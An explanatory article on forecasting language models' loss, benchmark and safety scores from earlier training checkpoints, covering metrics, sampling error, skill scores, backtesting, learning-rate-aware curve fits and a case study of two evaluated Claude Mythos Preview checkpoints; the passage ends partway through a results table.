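# Forecasting a model's capability and safety scores from its earlier training checkpoints

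## What checkpoints are and what can be forecast from them

Training a large language model takes weeks or months, and developers save and test copies of the model at intervals along the way. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Forecasting from checkpoints means using the scores of early checkpoints, often together with the records of other models, to predict later scores, such as the model's prediction error, the number of exam questions it answers correctly, and how often it gives a harmful answer.

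Forecasting from checkpoints is useful largely because training is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. It estimates the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour, and the largest companies train far bigger models. A developer who could tell after a week that such a run was going wrong would save most of that money by stopping it.

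### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that start at random values. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the training program feeds the model text from web pages, papers and code. It compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Each adjustment is called a step and uses a batch of text. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models from the research group EleutherAI that were trained on batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens per step. Each model processed about 300 billion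 tokens over 143,000 steps.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example requests and good replies. Many then use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model writes its own answers, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more probable.

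Real training plans have more stages than this outline. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge ("midtraining"). They then used another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to improve its handling of long documents. These three stages took about 47 of the 56 days. Fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning followed.

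A run is one training of one model from start to finish, with fixed settings and a fixed data plan. Researchers often treat each stage of training as a separate run, because the data, the objective and the most informative measurement all change between stages. For *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 public runs to test forecasting methods and sorted most of them by stage into pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

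### What developers measure on a checkpoint

A checkpoint holds the model's parameters at one point in a training run, so anyone who has it can test it like a finished model, including with tests written after the run. A training log contains only the numbers recorded during the run, typically the loss and a few technical quantities. This is enough to forecast loss, but forecasting benchmark scores or safety measures requires that someone kept the checkpoints or tested them during the run.

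Any number measured on a checkpoint is a metric. Four kinds matter here.

*Loss* is the model's average prediction error on text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat, and lower is better. A loss of 2 nats per token means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5% (that is, $e^{-2}$), in the geometric mean. The number depends on the text as well as the model: a checkpoint may have a loss of 2 on news articles and 1 on computer code, so two losses are comparable only when they come from the same text, cut into tokens in the same way.

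*Benchmark accuracy* is the share of test questions that a model gets right. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses ten multiple-choice benchmarks and counts a question as correct when the model gives the right answer a higher probability than any wrong one, after correcting for answer length. Random guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. Accuracy changes only when the right answer becomes, or stops being, the most probable one. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 10% to 30% but still gives a wrong answer 40%, its accuracy does not change.

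*Reward* is the average score of the model's own answers during reinforcement learning. If a program gives 1 for a correct solution to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise, a mean reward of 0.4 means that 40% of the sampled solutions were correct. In one case from Zhao and colleagues' collection, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trains on mathematics prompts for 430 steps. The forecaster sees the first fifth of the run and must predict whether the mean reward will keep rising.

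A *safety metric* tracks behaviour that developers want to avoid, such as the share of a fixed list of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Other safety metrics don't involve conversation. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, discusses memorisation, in which a model can reproduce a passage of its training data word for word. This is serious if the passage contains personal information. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) uses a set of AI-risk evaluations from Anthropic to study how relative risks emerge during pretraining. Comparing safety scores across training stages requires care, because a pretrained checkpoint may give few harmful answers only because it failed to understand the requests, while a fine-tuned one may give equally few because it learned to refuse.

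### Tokens, steps or compute

A forecaster has to place the checkpoints along an axis, and there are three common ones. Steps are the simplest, since checkpoint files usually carry a step number. Tokens are better for comparing runs with different batch sizes, because a step on four million tokens is not the same amount of training as a step on two million. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations, also takes in the size of the model. The usual approximation is

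$$C = 6ND,$$

with $N$ now standing for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training tokens. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), a model card from an open project that trains language models in public, has all three quantities in its title, and the formula roughly reproduces the first from the other two: 6 × 6.7 billion × 7 billion comes to about 2.8 × 10²⁰.

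The choice of axis changes which checkpoints count as equally far along. At step 1,000, every Pythia model has processed the same 2.1 billion tokens, but the 12-billion-parameter model has used about 170 times as much compute as the 70-million-parameter one. The number of tokens per step can also change during a single model's training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition (2026)* lists Olmo 3 checkpoints up to step 1,413,814 in pretraining, after which the count restarts and runs to about 47,600 in midtraining. Combined with the token counts for the 7-billion-parameter model, these figures imply roughly 4.2 million tokens per step in pretraining and 2.1 million in midtraining. Plotting both stages on one step axis would therefore make midtraining look twice as long, relative to pretraining, as it was in tokens.

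The horizon of a forecast is the amount of training between the last observed checkpoint and the one whose score is being predicted. For the largest Pythia model, a forecast made at step 23,000 for step 43,000 has a horizon of 20,000 steps, which is equivalent to 42 billion tokens or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Zhao and colleagues express the horizon as a fraction of the planned run, which lets them compare runs of very different lengths.

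### Two sources of a forecast

An own-history forecast uses only the most direct evidence about a run, the scores of its own earlier checkpoints. The forecaster fits a curve to these scores and extends it. The forecast's accuracy depends on whether the trend continues, and there are ordinary reasons why it might not.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Developers usually raise it over the first steps (warm-up) and lower it towards the end (cooldown), and these changes affect the shape of the loss curve. For example, Zhao and colleagues note that a flat loss during warm-up does not necessarily mean the model has stopped learning. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is also not equivalent to a finished model that has processed the same amount of text, because only the finished model has gone through the cooldown. Magnusson and colleagues exclude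 intermediate checkpoints when they fit their formula for loss against compute, because accounting for the learning-rate schedule would require more terms.

Changes to the training data, some of them unplanned, are another reason forecasts can fail. In the retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter model, Marin says that the team did not plan the training phases in advance but decided on them as timelines and available data changed. The account of the 32-billion-parameter successor describes the same approach, and also reports that the loss became unstable around steps 70,000 to 80,000 and Marin had to find a remedy mid-run. A curve fitted at step 50,000 could not account for these later events. Some abilities also appear abruptly while the average loss falls smoothly, as Barez and colleagues point out, so a flat score may be a poor guide to the next one.

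The other source is the record of other models. The most orderly kind of record is a ladder, a series of smaller models trained with the same recipe to predict a larger one. For DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues built ladders of 14 model sizes. They trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter and used software that sets the batch size and learning rate for each size by rule. Forecasters can also use sweeps, which are groups of runs that differ only in one or a few settings, such as the learning rate, or looser collections of past runs. A run's written settings belong in this category too, because a learning rate is informative only to a forecaster who knows what similar values did in other runs.

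A forecaster who uses results from other models has to ask whether those models are comparable to the one being forecast. Statisticians formalise this condition as exchangeability. Magnusson and colleagues argue that published models are a weak basis for comparison because they differ in data, optimiser and design all at once. Biderman and colleagues instead trained every size of Pythia on the same data in the same order. That removes some differences, though a recipe can still behave differently at an untested size.

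Forecasters can combine the two sources. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) froze a forecast on 25 August 2026 for the Marin Hero Run, the public training of a model with about 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are used for each token. They had five loss measurements from the first 3.84% of the run and the records of four smaller models on the same ladder. Li and Liu had to rely on the smaller models to forecast how the loss would change over the remaining 96%, because such early measurements show the run's current loss but very little about its later course.

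### Who needs such forecasts

Researchers who train many models need to decide which runs to continue. Zhao and colleagues write that a researcher reads the settings, watches the early part of the training curve and stops a run that looks unpromising, while the AI agents that now carry out experiments on their own train every run to the end. Teams face a related decision before starting a large run, when they test several training datasets on small models and choose one. Ranking the datasets correctly matters more here than predicting an exact score for each.

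Developers of the most capable models can also use forecasts to plan safety tests during training, as their own safety frameworks may require. A thorough test for a dangerous ability takes preparation, so it helps to know some weeks ahead when the ability is likely to appear. Outsiders can't easily tell how far companies do this. In *Position*, a paper calling for more study of the training process, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) say that laboratories use predictions of loss to plan runs and notice trouble early. This claim is apparently based on personal communication, since the researchers know of no clear public account. They see extending such predictions to capabilities, biases and safety as the open problem.

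### Where the public evidence comes from

To test a forecasting method on anything beyond logged loss, a researcher needs runs whose checkpoints, or at least their scores, are public. Most of these runs come from a handful of suites, including Pythia, DataDecide and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, which began with *OLMo (2024)*. *Gemstones*, by McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, released another suite, built to vary the shape of the network.

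| Suite | Described by | Models | Public checkpoints | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Biderman and colleagues | 16, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 154 per model | size; data with or without near-duplicates |
| OLMo, first release | *OLMo* | one of 1 billion, two of 7 billion | more than 500, at intervals of 1,000 steps | size, training variant |
| Olmo 3 | Ettinger and colleagues | 7 and 32 billion | all intermediate ones, from every stage | size, stage, type of fine-tuning |
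| DataDecide | Magnusson and colleagues | 1,050, from 4 million to 1 billion | more than 30,000 in all | 25 data recipes, 14 sizes, 3 random seeds |
| Gemstones | McLeish and colleagues | up to 2 billion | more than 4,000 in all | network shape, learning rate, cooldown |

Unlike these suites, Marin lets outsiders follow training runs in progress, so a forecaster can commit to a prediction before the outcome exists. *About Delphi* describes Marin's Delphi suite as a recipe that turns a compute budget into a model, the models trained with that recipe at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, and a formula that predicts the larger models from the smaller ones.

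The suites are useful for different questions. Pythia saves checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps, so it covers the start of training in unusual detail. But its models were trained on 300 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3. DataDecide is the best suite for studying the effects of data and chance, although at every model size except the largest, the second and third repetitions stop after a quarter of the target compute.

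Frontier developers publish few checkpoint series. Many companies release no parameters, and those that do generally release the finished model, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious (2025)* calls only the final artifact of a long development process. When Biderman and colleagues compared model families for the Pythia paper, they counted one checkpoint for GPT-3, two for OPT and eight for BLOOM. The choice remains narrow. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations (2026)*, a neuroscience study that followed one model through training, used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 because it was, as far as its authors knew, the best model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints. Series from later training stages can be even shorter. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses all seven released checkpoints of the instruction-following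 version of the same model.

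## Defining the target and the baseline to beat

A forecast needs a target precise enough that two people who test the same checkpoint would agree on whether the forecast was right. For example, a forecaster could replace the vague target "coding ability near the end of training" with "the share of these 200 programming problems that the checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens solves on its first attempt, with this prompt, a Python interpreter and at most one million tokens per problem." The forecaster should settle these details before fitting any curve, because someone who picks the target after seeing the scores can pick one that happens to fit.

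### Choosing the metric and the test conditions

The metric should matter for some decision and change steadily enough to forecast, but these requirements often conflict. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the usual scores of 30 benchmarks, such as accuracy, with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. When they used small models to predict the results of a 13-billion-parameter model, bits per byte gave a lower relative error on 73% of the benchmarks. The error fell from 23.6% to 1.0% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, but rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Even where bits per byte is easier to forecast, a developer who wants to know how many programs will run must still convert it into a pass rate, which adds error.

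The forecaster should also specify the future checkpoint in tokens, steps or compute, and state whether it will go through a cooldown or fine-tuning before the test. "The final model" is a poor target if the developer may still extend the run.

Test conditions also matter, most of all for models that use tools and work on a problem for a long time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions on seven benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens per attempt added 11.9 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, raising it from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. Letting models submit further answers to the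 exam questions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct. If a developer changes such a setting between two checkpoints, the effect can easily be mistaken for progress in training. Readers often can't check for this, since McFadyen and colleagues found no token limit in 42 of the 61 published sources they examined.

A fixed limit can also hide part of the improvement in newer models, because McFadyen and colleagues found that these models usually gain more from large token budgets. AISI accepts this drawback in one of its own test suites. Its May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, explains that the suite allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Even so, one recent model solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks can't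 measure further gains. Where the evaluator can afford it, it is better to run long attempts and record how many tokens each success took. The same attempts then give a success rate at every smaller limit, which is how McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves.

### How sampling error hides trends

Suppose a checkpoint answers 30% of 200 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those the developer could have asked, the standard error of the score is

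$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 percentage points. For the difference between two checkpoints, each tested on its own sample of 200 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 3.2^2}$, about 4.6 points. Two equally able checkpoints would therefore differ by up to 9 points in 95% of such comparisons. If the later checkpoint were truly 3 points better, it would still get the lower score about one time in four. Shrinking the 9-point margin to 3 would take about 1,800 questions per test.

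Using the same questions for every checkpoint is much cheaper. The forecaster then works with the difference on each question, which is 1 if only the later checkpoint answers correctly, −1 if only the earlier one does, and 0 otherwise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of the average difference as

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s_B - s_A)}{n}},$$

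where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two checkpoints' scores on a question. Say the earlier checkpoint gets 60 of 200 questions right and the later one 72, having gained 20 and lost 8. The improvement is 6 points. Treating the tests as independent gives a standard error of 4.7 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. The paired standard error is 2.6 points, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

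These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same passage provide less information than ten about different passages, so the standard error has to account for the correlation within each group. Developers seem to neglect such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 4.6 points would actually be about 8 to 12.

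A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, the variation in answers was usually larger, so averaging several answers per question can make a comparison considerably more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends repeated answers, but advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) just to reduce the variance.

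Some noise remains even with fixed questions and no randomness in the answers, because each stretch of training changes the model a little in ways that don't last. Heineman and colleagues found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints. Benchmarks with more of this noise tended to have larger forecast errors (a correlation of 0.65 across tasks). Averaging the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints reduced the error of forecasts for a larger model on 20 of 30 benchmarks.

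A developer can check the whole procedure with little effort by testing one checkpoint twice, as if it were two different checkpoints. If the scores differ by more than the stated error allows, the developer has either underestimated the error or let some condition change between tests.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are a rare public case of one evaluator testing two checkpoints of a leading model. The test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, AISI reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

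By Fisher's exact test, chance could easily produce such a gap. The two checkpoints had nine successes in 20 attempts between them. If they were equally capable, all 167,960 ways of distributing those successes among the attempts would be equally likely. In 62,120 of them, the split between the checkpoints is at least as uneven as three against six, so equally capable checkpoints would show a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (two-sided p ≈ 0.37).

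The checkpoints could still differ. The best single estimate is that the success rate doubled, but a 95% interval for the change (by Newcombe's method) runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 60. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint, each using up to 100 million tokens.

Both results come from the same 32-step simulation, with ten attempts and a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI doesn't say in either post whether it kept the agent software, prompts and simulation version the same. McFadyen and colleagues, who reused AISI's data, describe the agent as a standard one with common security tools, but they don't compare the two rounds of testing. Part of the gap could therefore come from differences in setup, though nothing in the posts suggests that it does.

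Other results support a real improvement. The earlier checkpoint never completed AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value for that gap alone is about 0.21, which is again weak evidence. The number of steps completed would be a better forecasting target than full completions, because an attempt that stops at step 30 would then count for more than one that stops at step 5. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps.

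The case also shows why records should identify the exact checkpoint. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of a public dispute to two checkpoints sharing a name. Some people had used the early checkpoint's scores to judge Mythos Preview about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. This was roughly true of that checkpoint, but the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. AISI's posts give no figure for the amount of training between the two checkpoints, so forecasters cannot use them to calculate a rate of improvement per token.

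### The last-value forecast and the skill score

The last-value forecast, which meteorologists call a persistence forecast, is the prediction that the metric will stay at its last measured value. It takes no work to produce, and any method that can't beat it is no better than reading the latest score. For the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, the forecast would have been 30%, and the ten attempts in May are too few to rule out that value.

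The skill score measures how far a forecast improves on it:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute error of the forecast}}{\text{mean absolute error of the last-value forecast}}.$$

Suppose the last observed loss is 2.90 and a forecaster predicts the loss at three later checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Forecast | Outcome | Error of forecast | Error of last value (2.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
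| A | 2.75 | 2.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 2.64 | 2.70 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| C | 2.54 | 2.65 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Mean | | | 0.073 | 0.183 |

The skill is 1 − 0.073/0.183 = 0.6, so the forecast's error was 60% smaller than the error from using the last value. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that matches the last value's error scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Skill has no lower limit. If the loss had instead levelled off at 2.88, 2.87 and 2.87, the same forecast would have had a skill of about −7.6, because repeating the last value would have been almost exactly right. A few flat runs can therefore dominate an average. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by taking the geometric mean of the error ratios, so that halving the error on one run and doubling it on another cancel out. For reinforcement learning, they also leave out 17 of their 150 runs, in which the logged series doesn't change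 after the observed part.

Noise can also make a forecaster look skilful. If a model's true accuracy stays at 30% and developers test each checkpoint on a fresh set of 200 questions, the last-value forecast's error contains the sampling error in both the old score and the new one. Averaging many past scores removes most of the error in the old score, and would give a skill of nearly 0.3 without predicting any change. When scores are noisy, the average of the last few checkpoints is a fairer baseline. Zhao and colleagues similarly use an average over 2% of the run as the "last value" for loss curves.

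### Backtesting from successive cut-off points

A backtest applies a forecasting method to runs whose outcomes are already known, using only what a forecaster would have known at the time. For example, in a run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 10,000, the forecaster hides everything after step 20,000, fits the method to the rest and predicts the score at step 40,000. The forecaster then moves both the cut-off and the target forward 10,000 steps at a time until the cut-off reaches step 80,000, which gives seven forecasts with the same 20,000-step horizon. Repeating this with other horizons shows how quickly the errors grow as the horizon lengthens.

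The forecaster has to redo every choice at each cut-off, including the formula for the curve and the removal of odd-looking points. A forecast made at step 30,000 can fairly use a planned learning-rate schedule, which the developer knew in advance, but not a change of data that the team decided on at step 60,000. The definition of the target can also depend on information from after the cut-off. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, at first dated the arrival of an ability to the point where a run reached half of its own maximum score, which no forecaster can know before the run ends. Howe switched to a fixed threshold after one outlier late in training broke this definition.

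Seven forecasts from a single run are much weaker evidence than forecasts from seven runs, because one unusual stretch of training in that run affects several of its forecasts at once. A backtest also can't fully protect against a forecaster who tries many methods and keeps the one that did best. Howe guarded against this by fixing the forecasting rule in advance and scoring it once on new runs.

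### Interval coverage

A forecast should include a range as well as a single number. Zhao and colleagues, for example, ask each forecaster for a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile. 80% of outcomes should fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and interval coverage is the share of outcomes that do. If only half do, the forecaster is overconfident.

Coverage means little without the width of the intervals, because an interval from 0% to 100% accuracy always contains the score. The interval must also allow for measurement error in the outcome. If a forecast of a checkpoint's true accuracy has a standard error of 2 points, and the 200-question test used to measure it has a standard error of 3.2 points, the interval for the reported score must reflect a combined standard error of about 3.8 points.

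Measuring coverage takes many forecasts. Howe's intervals targeted 90% coverage and contained 15 of 15 outcomes on runs held back from calibration, then 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 on runs with new settings. These are good results, but intervals with a true coverage of only 80% would contain 10 of 10 outcomes about one time in nine. Measuring a coverage of 90% to within 5 points would take about 140 independent forecasts.

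### Leakage from related runs

Suppose a developer trains a model for 50,000 steps and then continues training from that point twice, with different learning rates. The two runs have the same scores up to step 50,000 and probably similar scores afterwards. If a forecaster fits a method to one run and tests it on the other, the fitting data already contain information about the test scores. This leakage makes the method look better than it will be on a new run.

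Zhao and colleagues therefore keep all runs that resume or branch off from one another on the same side of the train-test split. They also remove the test runs' sweeps from the forecasters' training data, although they report that some links to test runs remained in the data for their own trained model. Including related runs in the prompt cut the error of language-model forecasts on loss curves by 39%. Using related runs is legitimate if they finished before the forecast date, but the resulting score applies to the next run in a familiar sweep and may not hold for a new recipe.

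### Why rank correlation is not enough

Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the forecasts matches the order of the outcomes, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It ignores the size of the errors. If a benchmark score rises at every checkpoint, any forecast that also rises every time has a rank correlation of 1, even if the forecast is 20 points too low throughout.

A forecast can also have a high rank correlation but come too late to be useful. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed, and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence by copying. One rule was based on when an internal mechanism that forms before this ability appeared. Another was based on when the training loss fell below a threshold. Both ordered the runs almost correctly, with the same rank correlation of 0.977. But the mechanism appeared a median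 of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the run, while the loss crossed its threshold only 50 steps before, and in at least one run 25 steps after. The loss rule was mostly detecting the change as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone, but called that plan a mistake and now also reports the warning time.

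## Extrapolating loss and reward curves from the run itself

For an own-history forecast of pretraining loss, the usual formula is a power law,

$$L(D) = L_0 + A \cdot D^{-g},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and the forecaster estimates the other three constants from the run. $L_0$ is the floor, a loss that the curve approaches without ever reaching it. $A$ sets the size of the gap above the floor, and $g$ sets how quickly the gap closes. Each doubling of the tokens multiplies the gap by $2^{-g}$.

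### Fitting a power law by hand

Three losses are enough to find all three constants, and the arithmetic is easy if each comes at twice the tokens of the one before. Suppose a run has losses of 3.10, 2.80 and 2.62 at 10, 20 and 40 billion tokens. The first doubling lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.18, which is 60% as much. Under a power law this ratio stays the same, so the next doubling should lower the loss by 0.6 × 0.18 ≈ 0.11, to 2.51 at 80 billion tokens. All the remaining falls together come to

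$$0.108 + 0.065 + 0.039 + \dots = \frac{0.108}{1 - 0.6} = 0.27,$$

which puts the floor at 2.62 − 0.27 = 2.35. The exponent follows from $2^{-g} = 0.6$, so $g$ is about 0.74.

Suppose the last loss was 2.63 instead of 2.62, a difference that could easily be noise. The second fall is then 0.17, the ratio drops to 0.57, and the floor rises to 2.41.

| Tokens | Forecast if the last loss is 2.62 | Forecast if it is 2.63 | Difference |
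|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 2.51 | 2.53 | 0.02 |
| 160 billion | 2.45 | 2.48 | 0.03 |
| 640 billion | 2.38 | 2.43 | 0.05 |
| Floor | 2.35 | 2.41 | 0.06 |

An error of 0.01 in one measurement becomes an error of about 0.06 in the estimated floor. An error in the middle measurement changes the estimate even more. Replacing 2.80 with 2.81 lowers it to 2.26. The estimate depends on how fast the falls are shrinking, here from 0.30 to 0.18. That difference is only 0.12, so an error of 0.01 or 0.02 is a substantial part of it.

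The fit is still useful over a short horizon. At 80 billion tokens, the two forecasts in the table differ by 0.02, while a last-value forecast would miss by about 0.1. Over many doublings, the forecast depends almost entirely on the estimated floor, so its range should cover every floor that fits the data about equally well.

Real logs contain hundreds or thousands of losses, and forecasters choose the formula's constants to minimise the error over all of them. This averages out much of the noise, but it doesn't help if the true curve has a different shape from the formula, as it often does when the learning rate changes.

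### How the learning rate changes the curve

A power law in tokens suits a run with a constant learning rate. When the learning rate falls, as it does in a cooldown, the loss drops faster than the power law predicts. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed an early formula that covers both effects ("annealing" means lowering the learning rate):

$$L(s) = L_0 + A \cdot S_1^{-a} - C \cdot S_2.$$

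Here $L(s)$ is the loss at step $s$, and $L_0$, $A$, $a$ and $C$ are constants. $S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps up to $s$. It replaces the token count because a step at a low learning rate moves the parameters less, and so makes less progress along the power law.

$S_2$ measures how much the learning rate has fallen. If the learning rate falls by $d$ at one step, this adds $d$ to $S_2$ at that step, $\lambda d$ at the next, $\lambda^2 d$ at the one after, and so on. Tissue and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.999, so a fall of $d$ eventually adds about $1{,}000d$ in total. They spread the effect over time because, in experiments where they lowered the learning rate over 100 to 2,000 steps and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the learning rate began to rise.

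For a model with 594 million non-embedding parameters and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, the estimated values were a floor of $L_0 = 2.628$, an exponent of $a = 0.550$, $A = 0.429$ and $C = 0.411$.

With these constants, we can calculate the forecast error for a run that holds the learning rate at its peak for 48,000 steps and then lowers it steadily to zero over another 12,000. At step 48,000, $S_1$ is 9.6 and $S_2$ is 0, so the loss is 2.752. At step 60,000, $S_1$ is 10.8 and $S_2$ is about 0.183, so the loss is 2.669. A power law fitted to the first 48,000 steps would predict only about a sixth of this drop, because it would forecast 2.737, the loss the run would reach if the learning rate never fell.

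In their main test, Tissue and colleagues fitted the constants to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a gradually falling one. They then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs with schedules they had not used for fitting. The mean error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 at these losses, well below the cooldown drop of 0.083 in the example. One of the predicted runs raised the learning rate several times, which neither fitted run did after warm-up.

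These results are strong, but forecasting is harder in the middle of a run. While the learning rate is constant, $S_2$ is zero, so the run's history contains no information about $C$. The forecaster has to estimate $C$ from another run of the same model or from a short trial cooldown branched off a checkpoint. The law also assumes that the data, batch size and peak learning rate stay the same, so it can't account for an unplanned change of data. Zhao and colleagues cite a later law of this kind, the multi-power law of Luo and colleagues (2025), which uses additional power laws to describe the effect of learning-rate decay.

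Another option is to extrapolate only within the constant part of the schedule. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this to avoid long trial runs. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, at constant learning rates between 0.00008 and 0.002. Each run lasted about 120 billion tokens, and they used the plain power law to extend its loss curve to 500 billion. They then fitted a parabola to the losses at different learning rates to find the best rate for each model size and amount of data.

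To check the resulting rule, Zhou and colleagues trained models of 4 and 12 billion parameters on the full 500 billion tokens. These models did better on two knowledge benchmarks than models whose learning rate came from a rival method, which tunes a small model and converts its settings by fixed rules. This is good evidence that the rule picks useful learning rates, but only indirect evidence that the extrapolated losses were accurate. By the arithmetic above, if the curve fitted for one learning rate falls too steeply, its extrapolated loss will be too low, and the forecaster may choose that learning rate because of the error.

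### Weighing many possible curves

A single fitted curve doesn't show how many others would fit the data almost as well. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a large set of possible curves, each with a prior probability, and raises the probability of those that come close to the observed points. The forecast is the probability-weighted average of all the curves, and the spread of the curves gives a range.

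Suppose the forecaster uses only the two curves in the table above and considers them equally likely. The measured loss at 80 billion tokens is then 2.52, with a measurement error of about 0.01. The first curve missed by 0.008 and the second by 0.014. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the first curve now has a probability of about 65%. The forecast for 160 billion tokens is the weighted average of the curves' predictions, 2.447 and 2.479, which is about 2.458.

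A realistic set contains infinitely many curves, and averaging over them separately for each new run is slow. LC-PFN, a neural network published by Adriaensen and colleagues in 2023, moves this computation into its own training. It is a prior-data fitted network (PFN). Its developers generated synthetic learning curves from a prior, hid the later part of each, and trained the network to give a probability distribution for the hidden values. The training objective is to assign high probability to the true values. Over many curves drawn from the prior, the Bayesian forecast does this best, so the network learns to approximate that forecast. The trained network can then forecast a new run in one pass, without any fitting.

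The approximation forecasts well only if its prior suits the curves. Zhao and colleagues point out that LC-PFN's prior consists of curves that level off over up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data), which is not how language models are usually pretrained. To use it, they rescaled each run so that 1% of the planned training counted as one epoch. LC-PFN also gets no information about the learning-rate schedule. Its error was 44% of the last-value forecast's error on pretraining runs where warm-up took up at least half of the observed part, and 32% on the other runs. These two groups mostly came from different projects, so warm-up may not be the only cause of the difference.

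### Results on public loss curves

The Tea Leaves benchmark, which Zhao and colleagues built from their 682 public runs, is the broadest test of these methods. A forecaster gets the first 20% of a run, usually as ten averages, each covering 2% of the planned training. It must predict the metric at 30%, 40% and so on up to 100%. Zhao and colleagues tested curve-fitting methods and 11 general-purpose language models on this task. The language models also received the run's settings, a description and excerpts of the training code.

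| Type of run | Runs scored | Skill of the best language model | Skill of LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 150 | 0.70 (Claude Opus 5) | 0.66 |
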